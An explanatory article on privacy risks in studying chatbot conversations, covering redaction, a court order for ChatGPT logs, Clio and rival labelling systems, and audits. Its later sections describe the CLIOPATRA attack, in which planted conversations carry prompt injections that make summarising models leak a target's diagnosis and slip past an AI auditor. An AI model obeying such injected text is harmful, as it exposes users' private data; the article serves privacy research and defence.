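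To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47 to 48% of these people. Three models that anyone can download named 15 to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Many of the people were journalists, filmmakers or company founders with their own websites, so these rates would not apply to a random user. The rates also varied by profession, and on average the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors.

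An attacker also needs to know which matches to believe, as the census dispute showed. In the six strongest setups, 18 to 45% of all answers were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of those the model rated as highly confident.

### How much better redaction helps

Li and colleagues compared redaction methods on 53 of the real interviews, chosen because an earlier attack had traced each to one person or a small group. Three models tried to identify the interviewees from the redacted versions. The last column gives the share of 4,758 pairs of facts that survived redaction. Each pair links something about the interviewee's background to something they reported or believed.

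| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Name recognition (Presidio) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list made for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59.3% |
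| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

Name recognition kept nearly everything, including the details the attackers needed. The detailed instructions did worse than the minimal ones, possibly because they also told the model what to preserve. Replacing words at random under differential privacy stopped every attack at the stricter setting but left nothing to analyse. AURA has the best balance of privacy and usefulness in the table, though its developers ran the test themselves, and one attacker still identified six or seven people from each version. A public release also has to withstand every attacker who downloads it, including those with better models.

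Wen and Li's experiment suggests how fast that bar is rising. They used Presidio to redact 143 of the artificial interviews that at least one model had previously traced. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 26.6% of the redacted versions. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting, and the downloadable Kimi K3 identified 85.3%. GPT-4.1 Mini is also a small model, so time doesn't explain the whole gap. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting Kimi K3's rate to 56.6%, but it puts errors into the data. Some models also detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription mistakes and still named the right person.

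The outside information that could identify people in released conversations also grows over time. Li points out that some of the scientists described papers that were still under review, which will become searchable once they are published. Whoever released the conversations can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

### Twenty million conversations in court

A US court has considered whether redaction is enough when the readers are a known group. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence that it reproduces their articles. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later accepted 20 million, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample was drawn at random from December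 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

OpenAI objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the conversations related to their articles, and it offered to search for those. It also argued that de-identification cannot guarantee anonymity, citing AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 anonymised users, one of whom was identified by two Times reporters. The company added that even an anonymous conversation is private, so strangers who read it still intrude.

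Wang replied in December that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order that restricts what the parties may do with evidence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) relates. She also counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a safeguard, and held that conversations unrelated to the articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, according to the National Law Review. (Researchers need unrelated conversations for a similar reason, since a rate requires a denominator.)

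District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That test is deferential, so the ruling does not show that the logs are anonymous. It also does little to support public release, because a protective order binds the publishers' lawyers and experts but not someone who downloads WildChat.

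OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied with the order, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. In a second filing, from December, OpenAI (2025) mentions a further order to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. In March 2026, Wang told the company to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting logs. In early November 2026, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle claims without a trial, according to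 Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Who ends up in the data

People who consent to having their conversations collected differ from ordinary users. WildChat's users let strangers read their chats in return for free access. Mireshghallah and Li note that many could not afford a paid service or lived where providers blocked it. Visitors to the sites behind LMSYS-Chat-1M often came to compare models, which encourages trick questions and puzzles. Zaman and Garimella's donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than the populations of their countries. People may also hold back when they know others will read what they write, and those with the most sensitive histories may not donate.

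A larger sample does not fix the bias from relying on volunteers. Suppose an assistant endorses false beliefs about illness in 0.2% of ordinary conversations, nearly all of them with seriously ill people. If seriously ill people are half as common among volunteers, the volunteers' data will show a rate of about 0.1%, and collecting a million conversations will only make that wrong estimate look more precise. Researchers can reweight the data by country or language, which they can observe, but not by users' willingness to have their conversations read. The public collections are safer for finding out that a behaviour exists, or for testing an analysis before running it on private logs, than for estimating how common the behaviour is.

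The 20 million logs in the copyright case probably reflect everyday consumer use more closely, because the users could not choose whether to take part.

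## Summaries and counts made by language models

A provider that does not have to publish its users' conversations can avoid the bias of volunteer data by studying a random sample from all users. People could not read enough of these conversations, so a language model reads each one and answers a question about it. Software then groups or counts the answers, and researchers see only the groups and totals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have described such systems, which differ mainly in whether the model describes a conversation in its own words or picks a label from a fixed list.

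### One conversation inside Clio

Clio lets the model use its own words. Tamkin and colleagues published the stages and prompts of the 2024 version. To illustrate each stage with an invented case, suppose Anthropic's random sample includes the music teacher's request for an email to her oncologist, with the doctor's name, the town, the choir and the fasting still in it. The assistant writes the email and agrees that the fasting seems to be working.

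Clio first answers a set of questions, called facets, about every conversation. Ordinary software can answer some, such as how many turns the conversation had. A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads the transcript to answer others, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its instructions are to answer in at most two English sentences and, as the first of Clio's four privacy layers, to leave out names, locations, contact details and all other proper nouns. For the teacher, the answer might be "to draft an email to a doctor about fasting during cancer treatment". The later stages work from that answer, so they don't receive the town or the doctor's name.

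This layer depends on the model's judgement. The summary "To help a music teacher tell her oncologist about fasting before a choir concert" also contains no proper nouns, but an acquaintance could recognise her from it. Both versions leave out that the assistant agreed with her, because the model was asked what the user wanted. To study that behaviour, researchers would have to add a facet for whether the assistant endorsed a false belief about an illness.

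Next, a second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The teacher's answer is close to one about asking a cardiologist whether diet can replace a drug, and far from one about repairing a Python script.

Clio then groups the embeddings by k-means clustering. The analyst picks the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. No step can increase the total squared distance

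Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. K-means has no category for leftovers, so even a conversation unlike any other joins the nearest cluster. A higher *k* gives smaller, more specific clusters. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret, because they would tell abusers how much coordinated activity could go on without forming a cluster of its own.

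The second privacy layer is an aggregation threshold. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues do not give either minimum. If the teacher's conversation is in a cluster of 140 conversations from 120 accounts, Clio checks both counts.

A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 answers picked at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 closest answers outside it. It then writes a title of up to ten words, such as "Write to doctors about diet during medical treatment", and a two-sentence description. In a cluster of 140 answers, there is only a 36% chance that the model reads the teacher's answer. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the third privacy layer is another instruction to omit private information. The prompt in their appendix doesn't visibly contain this instruction, which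 may be in a part that changes with the facet. The prompt does instruct the model to make the description specific enough to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours, which could be risky if the distinguishing detail is one person's story.

The fourth layer is an auditor, a model that reads every title and description and rates how identifying it is. A score of 1 means the text could single out a person or very small group, 2 that it could identify a particular company, school or community, and 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio treats anything below 3 as private and removes it. Because the scale measures only how identifying a text is, a very sensitive text can still get the top score of 5. One example in the auditor's prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because it could be about anyone. The teacher's cluster would probably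 get a 5 as well.

A large sample yields thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions, groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. The target number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level. For a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the target for the middle level is 100 categories. The teacher's cluster might end up under "Help with letters and questions for doctors", and that category under "Give health and wellness advice".

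An analyst who opens the cluster sees its title, description, count of 140 and breakdowns by other facets, such as the share of conversations in English. A few authorised employees can also open the individual records. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the thresholds and the auditor, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the company can link those results to individual accounts. The four layers therefore protect the teacher from people who read research results, but much less from Anthropic itself.

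### What the 2024 tests measured

To test Clio's accuracy on conversations with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the list of topics. The researchers then supplied the list, and Clio assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It matched 94% of the conversations to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because some of the topics overlapped and partly because the model was evasive about them.

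The 94% figure shows that the summaries keep enough information to sort conversations by broad topic, but not that Clio finds the right topics by itself, because it was given the list of topics. When Clio had to create its own top-level categories for the same conversations, most were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

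Real conversations can be messier than artificial ones written to fit a topic, so the team compared 200 real conversations with their summaries. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the 100 ordinary conversations and 98% of the 100 that came from the company's filters for harmful content. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation about several things. If the teacher had gone on to ask for recipes and a lesson plan, the summary might have omitted her email. The team also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that in the average cluster 3% of conversations did not clearly belong.

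For the privacy test, the team ran the auditor on 5,000 real conversations and on the summaries and cluster descriptions produced from them. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. It found none in the cluster descriptions, nearly all of which scored 5, so the fourth layer apparently had nothing left to remove in this run.

Finding no private details in the last step is weaker evidence than finding none in 5,000 conversations would be, because that step rated clusters rather than individual conversations. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, there would have been about 50 clusters. If 5.8% of all cluster descriptions contained private details, a batch of 50 would still have none one time in twenty.

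The result also depends on the accuracy of the auditor, which classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. About half were real cluster descriptions with nothing private in them. The rest were similar, but models and people had added invented details, including names, addresses and financial information. Names are easier to spot than a combination of details that could identify someone, such as their job, illness and choir. Researchers outside Anthropic have since attacked summaries of this kind directly and found worse privacy.

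Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45.00 pays for the small model to read every transcript once. Each extra facet that needs another reading would add about $45. A person reading one conversation a minute would need about 1,700 hours to read them all.

### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues considered *k*-anonymity and differential privacy but judged both difficult to apply to Clio, because its output is rich text. The obstacle to *k*-anonymity is again that nobody can list every identifying detail in free text. Differential privacy needs a limit on how much one conversation can affect the output. Adding or removing one conversation changes a count by at most 1, so the publisher can add enough random noise to hide that change. The effect on Clio's output has no such simple limit. The teacher's conversation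 could supply any word of a description. It could also shift a cluster's centre slightly, so that other conversations change clusters and the model writes different descriptions for them. A later system, Urania, provides differential privacy but loses some detail.

Clio relies instead on several imperfect layers, so that one can catch what another misses. The fall from 10% to 1.5% means that the first instruction let through about 15% of the private cases. If three layers each independently missed 15%, about 0.3% (0.15³) would get past all of them, but if they all missed the same cases, 15% would. Models from one company carry out three of Clio's four layers, so an identifying clue that one of them misses may well get past the others, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth layer, the aggregation threshold, relies on counting rather than a model's judgement.

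### Fixed labels at OpenAI

OpenAI's economists took the other approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written with outside academics including the Harvard economist David Deming. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, the team took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and removed identifying details. Language models used as classifiers, which choose from a set of permitted answers, then labelled messages by topic, whether they concerned work, and what the user wanted. The researchers saw only the labels.

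The label for what the user wanted has three values: "asking" (for information or advice), "doing" (getting a piece of work done) and "expressing" (sharing feelings or role-playing). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives their shares as 49%, 40% and 11%. With seven broad topics and a yes-or-no label for work, there are at most 42 combinations. The teacher's message would probably be labelled "doing", "writing" and "not work". That combination fits so many messages that it reveals almost nothing about her. It also omits the cancer, the fasting and the assistant's agreement.

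The researchers also wanted to compare people in different jobs, so they had to link ChatGPT use to employment data. A person's occupation is a quasi-identifier, so the linked file would reveal more than either source alone. They used a data clean room, in which an outside company held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the clean room gave results only for groups of at least 100 users, and that 52% of managers' work messages concerned writing.

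The clean room provides input privacy against the researchers, and the minimum of 100 provides some output privacy against everyone else. Users still have to trust the outside company and whoever approves the queries. The minimum does not prevent differencing, since two large groups can differ by one person.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. It describes the dataset as one hundred thousand statistics, all based on classifiers that read redacted messages. A fixed label reveals little in a single table, but an attacker can recover a lot from many tables about the same people, as the census showed. OpenAI releases Signals with a delay and applies "differential privacy techniques", according to its *How India uses ChatGPT*.

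### How Microsoft and Google combine the two

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. Software removed direct identifiers, and a model wrote a short English summary of each conversation. All later steps used the summaries instead of the original text. A classifier assigned each conversation one of 12 fixed intents, such as "Symptom Questions & Health Concerns", and recorded whom the question was about and any condition the user had mentioned. Within each intent, a model read batches of summaries and sorted them into named clusters.

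The open clusters helped Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret the fixed labels. More than 40% of conversations fell under general health information, but the clusters inside that category mostly concerned particular treatments and diseases, so many of these users may have been asking about themselves. The classifier also assigned ambiguous conversations to the general category. The researchers therefore treat their figure for personal health questions, nearly one in five, as a lower bound.

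Fixed lists also cause problems when a conversation fits more than one category, as the music teacher's does. She has a question about her condition, but the list puts medical letters like hers under "Medical Paperwork", and each conversation gets only one intent. If the classifier chose "Medical Paperwork", a study of what cancer patients ask would miss her question.

Microsoft calls its process "eyes-off", meaning only software handles the conversations, and says no researcher saw the raw text. But clinicians checked the classifier by labelling a sample of conversations "available for human review". Costa-Gomes and colleagues don't explain where that sample came from or how often the clinicians agreed with the classifier. They also don't mention a minimum group size, although the smallest published clusters probably contain hundreds of conversations.

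Google has published the most detail about how well its labels work. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Google's software removes identifying details and replaces account identifiers with random ones. A model sorts the interactions into work and non-work and summarises them, and a clustering tool called OCTO groups the summaries. OCTO starts with single summaries and repeatedly merges the most similar ones, so researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters directly, as they would with k-means. It discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users. This left 550,407 clusters with about 27 interactions each, and a model wrote a title and summary for each cluster.

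Google then switches to fixed lists. A model assigns each cluster to an official US category of occupation and task, or of household activity, starting with the broadest level and working down. The team tested the process on 18,801 artificial interactions.

| Official list | Categories | Clusters given the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations, broad groups | 23 | 71.6% |
| Occupations, job titles | 1,016 | 42.5% |
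| Work tasks | 18,797 | 22.6% |
| Non-work activities, broad groups | 17 | 72.8% |
| Non-work activities, detailed | 456 | 23.7% |

A cluster's label counts as right if it matches the most common true category in the cluster, so an interaction grouped with unlike ones does not count as an error. The figures for broad categories are well below Clio's 94% on a similar number of categories, but Google's test was harder because it included typos, fragments and pasted spreadsheets, and the official categories overlap. For example, building a nest box with a child falls under different broad groups depending on whether the child lives in the household. People also struggle with these categories. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which employees and employers disagreed about the employee's broad occupation 24% of the time.

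Google's conclusions therefore rely mostly on broad groups, or on whether a task occurs at all. The 10-user minimum also applies to any combination of variables, such as occupation by country, which protects users in small groups that appear only when researchers combine two variables.

### Choosing between open clusters and fixed lists

| System | Are identifiers removed before the model reads? | Categories | Smallest group allowed |
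|---|---|---|---|
| Clio (2024) | No, the model leaves them out of its answers | Open clusters | Undisclosed |
| ChatGPT study (2025) | Yes | Fixed labels | 100 users in the clean room |
| Copilot health study (2026) | Yes | 12 fixed labels, then open clusters | None stated |
| ATLAS (2026) | Yes | Open clusters, then official lists | 10 users |

The minimums in the table are hard to compare because the groups serve different purposes. Anthropic publishes some of Clio's titles and descriptions, while Google's clusters are an intermediate step that only a small team can access. A revealing description would therefore do more harm in Anthropic's case.

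Fixed labels leak less private information than free text because researchers choose all the permitted answers before any model reads a conversation. If a teacher's message mentions a choir that could identify them, a classifier that misjudges the message can only put it in the wrong category, since no category mentions a choir. A model writing free text may include the choir in a published summary if it misjudges which details are identifying.

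Fixed labels also make better counts. Their definitions stay the same from month to month, so OpenAI could report that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over the study period. People can label a sample themselves and measure how often the model disagrees with them. With open clusters, the boundaries may change if the same data is clustered again. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of one cluster can understate how common it is.

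Counts from different companies are hard to compare unless the companies use the same list of categories. Google found that attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Anthropic had classified 45% of conversations on Claude.ai as automation in November 2025. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* points out that the two companies defined automation differently and studied different kinds of use, so the gap may be weak evidence of a difference between their users.

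Open clusters can reveal things nobody thought to include in a list of categories. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. They found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for it to be translated. Clio also uncovered a group of accounts reselling access to Claude.

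Clio can also use fixed lists. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than four million conversations, using the same US government database of job tasks that Google later used. They found that software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use.

A provider could use open clusters to find a problem and a fixed question to count it. Suppose an analyst examines a cluster about diet during medical treatment and suspects that the assistant too often agrees with patients' mistaken beliefs. She could add a yes-or-no facet, "Did the assistant endorse a false belief about an illness?", and run it on 250,000 conversations for about $110 at 2024 prices. But if the true rate were only 0.2%, a few wrong answers per thousand could badly distort the count.

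A researcher using Clio might not notice that an assistant endorses false beliefs. Clio groups conversations by what users request, so these cases are scattered among letters to doctors, investment plans and essays about the moon landing, and those clusters might not look unusual.

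## Attacks on aggregate summaries, and audits of them

Tamkin and colleagues found no private details in Clio's cluster descriptions, but nobody had been trying to put any there. Users write every conversation that Clio reads, so some could write conversations designed to influence its summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio from its published prompts and found that an outsider who adds conversations to the pool can sometimes read another user's diagnosis in the resulting summaries.

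### Forty-nine planted conversations

Suppose a neighbour of the music teacher knows that she is 58 and has been having night sweats. He wants to know what is wrong with her and suspects she has asked the assistant. Clio drops any group below a minimum size, which in the copy is 50 conversations. So the neighbour opens some accounts and writes 49 conversations about a 58-year-old woman with night sweats, none of which names a disease.

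If Clio groups the teacher's conversation with the attacker's 49, the group reaches 50 and Clio releases a description of it. Otherwise, the group stays at 49 and Clio drops it. The aggregation threshold was supposed to hide her among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote all the other conversations, so any disease in the description must come from hers.

In *Research highlight*, the differential privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines notes that specialists have known for decades that *k*-anonymity is vulnerable to attackers who add records of their own. The new part is getting a language model to reveal the disease. A model that summarises 50 answers would normally leave out a detail found in only one of them, so the planted conversations contain instructions aimed at Clio's models. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a model can treat text it is reading as instructions.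 One instruction makes the first model copy the planted sentence into its answer instead of paraphrasing it. Another, included in that answer, tells the model that writes the descriptions to include the medical history.

The attacker then searches all the released descriptions for one that matches the age, sex and symptom. He also has to know the minimum group size, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Annamalai and colleagues chose 50 because the model that writes Clio's cluster descriptions is given 50 answers per cluster, and the smallest cluster visible in the 2024 paper has 51.

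### How often the attack worked

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 100 target conversations based on artificial patient records covering 47 diseases. In each trial, the team mixed one target conversation and the planted conversations with 1,000 random chats from WildChat and ran the copy of Clio on them. The team did not attack Anthropic's systems or real users. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. The team repeated the trials with four families of models, and the table gives the number of targets out of 100.

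| Models running the copy | Disease still in the first model's answer | Target grouped with the planted chats | Disease correct, including guesses | Disease named with confidence | Confident and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49 | 43 | 39 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3 | 51 | 52 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 39 | 46 | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 | 73 | 89 | 81 | 65 | 64 |

The 39% for Claude overstates how much the summaries revealed. When no description seemed to match, the attacker guessed from the age, sex and symptom, and guessing alone is right for 22% of targets. The 39% comes from a version in which a model read the descriptions. A simpler version, which searched them for matching words, got 34 right, 17 from the descriptions and 17 from guesses. The attack's advantage also narrowed when the team improved the guessing model by giving it some worked examples. That model got 36 right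 by itself, while the word-search attack got 44.

The last two columns are more informative because they leave out guesses. The attacker names a disease only if a description matches, and otherwise abstains. With Claude models, the attacker would abstain on 83 of the 100 targets and be right about the other 17. The 65% in the paper's conclusion is the equivalent figure for Qwen models, which kept far more detail in their first answers and for which nobody had tuned Clio's prompts. With only 17 answers for Claude, the true accuracy could still be as low as about 80%, but across all four model families the attacker made one mistake in 121 confident answers.

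The attack gets harder as the pool grows, because the target's conversation could be placed in more groups. In a second set of trials, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, he could name the disease of 26 out of 100 targets in a pool of 1,000 chats, 8 in a pool of 10,000 and 2 in a pool of 100,000. The last result is a rough estimate, compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7%. It also comes from the pool closest in size to those in real use, since Anthropic's recent studies with outside researchers each used about 250,000 conversations.

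The targets were unusually easy to attack because the team told the model that wrote them to always mention the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history. Some real users write like this (Annamalai and colleagues quote WildChat messages that read like case notes), but many would leave out their age or spread the facts over several messages.

The same caution applies to a second experiment, on programming. The team wrote 100 requests to build an app, each containing a company name and an API key (a password that lets software use an online service). The keys were random 24-character strings, which are practically impossible to guess, and the attacker extracted 56 of them with Claude models. But each request asked for the name and key to appear exactly as written, which may have discouraged the first model from removing them.

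### Why the auditor missed it

Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's auditor, the model that rates how identifying each description is. They ran it on the 163 descriptions from which their attacker had confidently read a disease in the trials with 1,000 chats and five known symptoms (77 with Qwen, 37 with Gemma, 26 with Claude and 23 with Llama). The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the safest score, 5. The result was the same when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor for every model family.

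The auditor's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common demographic facts, and that the conditions were generic. Read alone, "a 58-year-old woman with night sweats and a history of lymphoma" could be any of thousands of people. Only the neighbour knows that the group would not exist without her, and a more capable model could not infer this from the description either. To catch the attack, the auditor would have to check the conversations behind the description, 49 of the 50 being nearly the same.

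The team therefore also designed a stealthier version of the attack, which varies the wording of the planted conversations and gets the describing model to write a harmless-looking sentence on another subject that includes the disease. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the number of diseases the attacker could name fell only from 26 to 25. With Gemma, the number of diseases fell from 37 to 13. Annamalai and colleagues expect that human reviewers would let such descriptions through, but they did not test this with any reviewers.

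One could object that the copy followed its instructions, which rule out proper nouns and contact details but not diseases, and that researchers who study health conversations need the summaries to include the disease. The team replies that Tamkin and colleagues claimed to protect privacy in a much broader sense, and that the programming experiment exposed company names, which are proper nouns. The reply is persuasive as a challenge to that claim. However, a stricter instruction to the first model would stop the attack only by removing the information that many studies examine.

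Other providers' systems may have similar weaknesses, but the team only sketches attacks on them. OpenAI's system uses a fixed-label classifier, so a planted instruction could not make it write out a diagnosis. But an attacker could use fake users to push a small group over the minimum of 100, then subtract them from the published count. The team did run its attack on Urania, the differentially private system that Kairouz helped design, where it was much less reliable.

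### Anthropic's definition of a privacy failure

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the aggregate results of three outside studies that used Clio, so anyone can now read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes a threat model, a statement of the attackers and harms that a system should withstand. The 2024 paper had no statement this explicit.

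Anthropic based its attacker on the "motivated intruder" in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone. They can search public records, the internet and earlier data releases, use AI chatbots, and question people who know the target. The ICO's examples include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to show that a dataset is badly protected. A correct guess does not count as identification unless the intruder can be fairly certain of it.

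Anthropic assumes that its intruder has the most capable AI models and knows fully how Clio works, including the questions asked in each study. But it limits his outside information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media and public chat collections. The ICO also tells publishers to consider the intruder's relationship to the target and what he already knows about her. A neighbour who has heard about the night sweats therefore fits the ICO's test better than Anthropic's. Annamalai and colleagues had this kind of attacker in mind.

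The test for the data itself comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that it released for consultation in July, sets three criteria:

- No record isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
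- No inference: the data supports no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

A conclusion is meaningful if it could affect the person's rights or interests and depends on that person's own data. If a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain traits often default, and applies this to a new customer, the records are not about her. The US Census Bureau made the same distinction when it excluded guesses that an attacker could have made without a person's answers. Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, so EU data protection law does not apply to it. If the data fails any of them, the publisher has to investigate further before deciding whether it is anonymous.

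Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a technique that works against a single person can be enough to disqualify it. But the attacker must also know when the technique has worked. In one of the draft's examples, someone infers salaries from company data and gets one employee's right but cannot tell which one, and this does not count. By that standard, the attack's 17 confident answers matter, but not its lucky guesses.

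Anthropic counts four outcomes as harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a fact to the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product

An attacker can do harm without narrowing a cluster down to one person. Showing that a cluster contains twenty particular people may be tolerable if it is about swimming but unacceptable if it is about leaving a partner.

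Anthropic does not count facts about large anonymous groups, however sensitive the subject, or findings that embarrass the company. It also excludes attempts to distort a study by planting conversations to make a topic look more popular, which it considers a research integrity problem.

Recovering a suppressed count is an intermediate case. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The release omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but readers can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. A statistical office would hide a second figure to prevent this. Anthropic considers the recovered count harmful only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above.

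That is defensible, since knowing that one frustrated user exists does not reveal who it was. But it is harder to reconcile with the first of the EDPB's criteria, because a topic and a level of frustration that together belong to one person look very much like an isolated record, in which case the draft would require further analysis. The absence of a value can also reveal something about a whole group. In another of the EDPB's examples, every member of a team answers a survey and none gives a score above 3 out of 5, so their manager learns that all of them are critical.

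### Two weeks of trying to identify users

Anthropic gave its threat model and the clusters from the three studies to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, and asked it to try to identify users or cause any of the other harms in the threat model. The lab, formerly the Computational Privacy Group, has a long record of breaking systems of this kind. The AI Security and Privacy Lab (2025) lists attacks on Diffix, a commercial product that added noise to database answers, and on Apple's system for collecting statistics from phones. It also reports finding errors in Google's privacy guarantees for aggregated location data from 300 million Maps users. Annamalai worked with the group on the Apple attack.

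The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. Anthropic reports that the lab identified no user and found no breach of the threat model. The lab recognised one popular open-source project. Many unrelated people had used the tool with Claude, and the cluster's description contained enough of its distinctive wording for the lab to link the cluster to the project with high confidence. This exposed no person or organisation, since anyone can use the project.

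The same thing could in principle happen with a company's private software, but only if many unrelated users had it, and the studies left out business customers. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, have the model keep less of the distinctive wording when it writes descriptions, and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

The lab's failure to identify anyone is better evidence than Clio's own auditor can give, because the lab could search the web and combine clues from different clusters. But the lab received the clusters after Clio had produced them, when it was too late to plant a conversation in the data Anthropic had sampled, so the audit did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*. A real attacker could also spend longer than the lab's two weeks and will have better models over time.

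| | Anthropic's 2024 test | *CLIOPATRA* | Imperial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers examined | Clio's own output | Output of a copy | Clio's output after staff review |
| Conversations | 5,000 real | 1,000 to 100,000 from WildChat, plus artificial targets | About 250,000 real in each of three studies |
| Attacker | None | Knows the target and plants conversations | Searches public sources |
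| Private facts found in descriptions | None | Diseases of 2 to 26% of targets with Claude models and five known symptoms | None about a person or organisation |

### Would anyone bother?

Anthropic knows that outsiders could plant conversations, but considers the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, end up in one cluster, and get past both the auditor and the staff who read every description. Anthropic says such an attack would aim to push a target into a cluster small enough to be revealing. It does not mention instructions to the model that writes the descriptions, which accounted for most of the attack's effect in *CLIOPATRA*.

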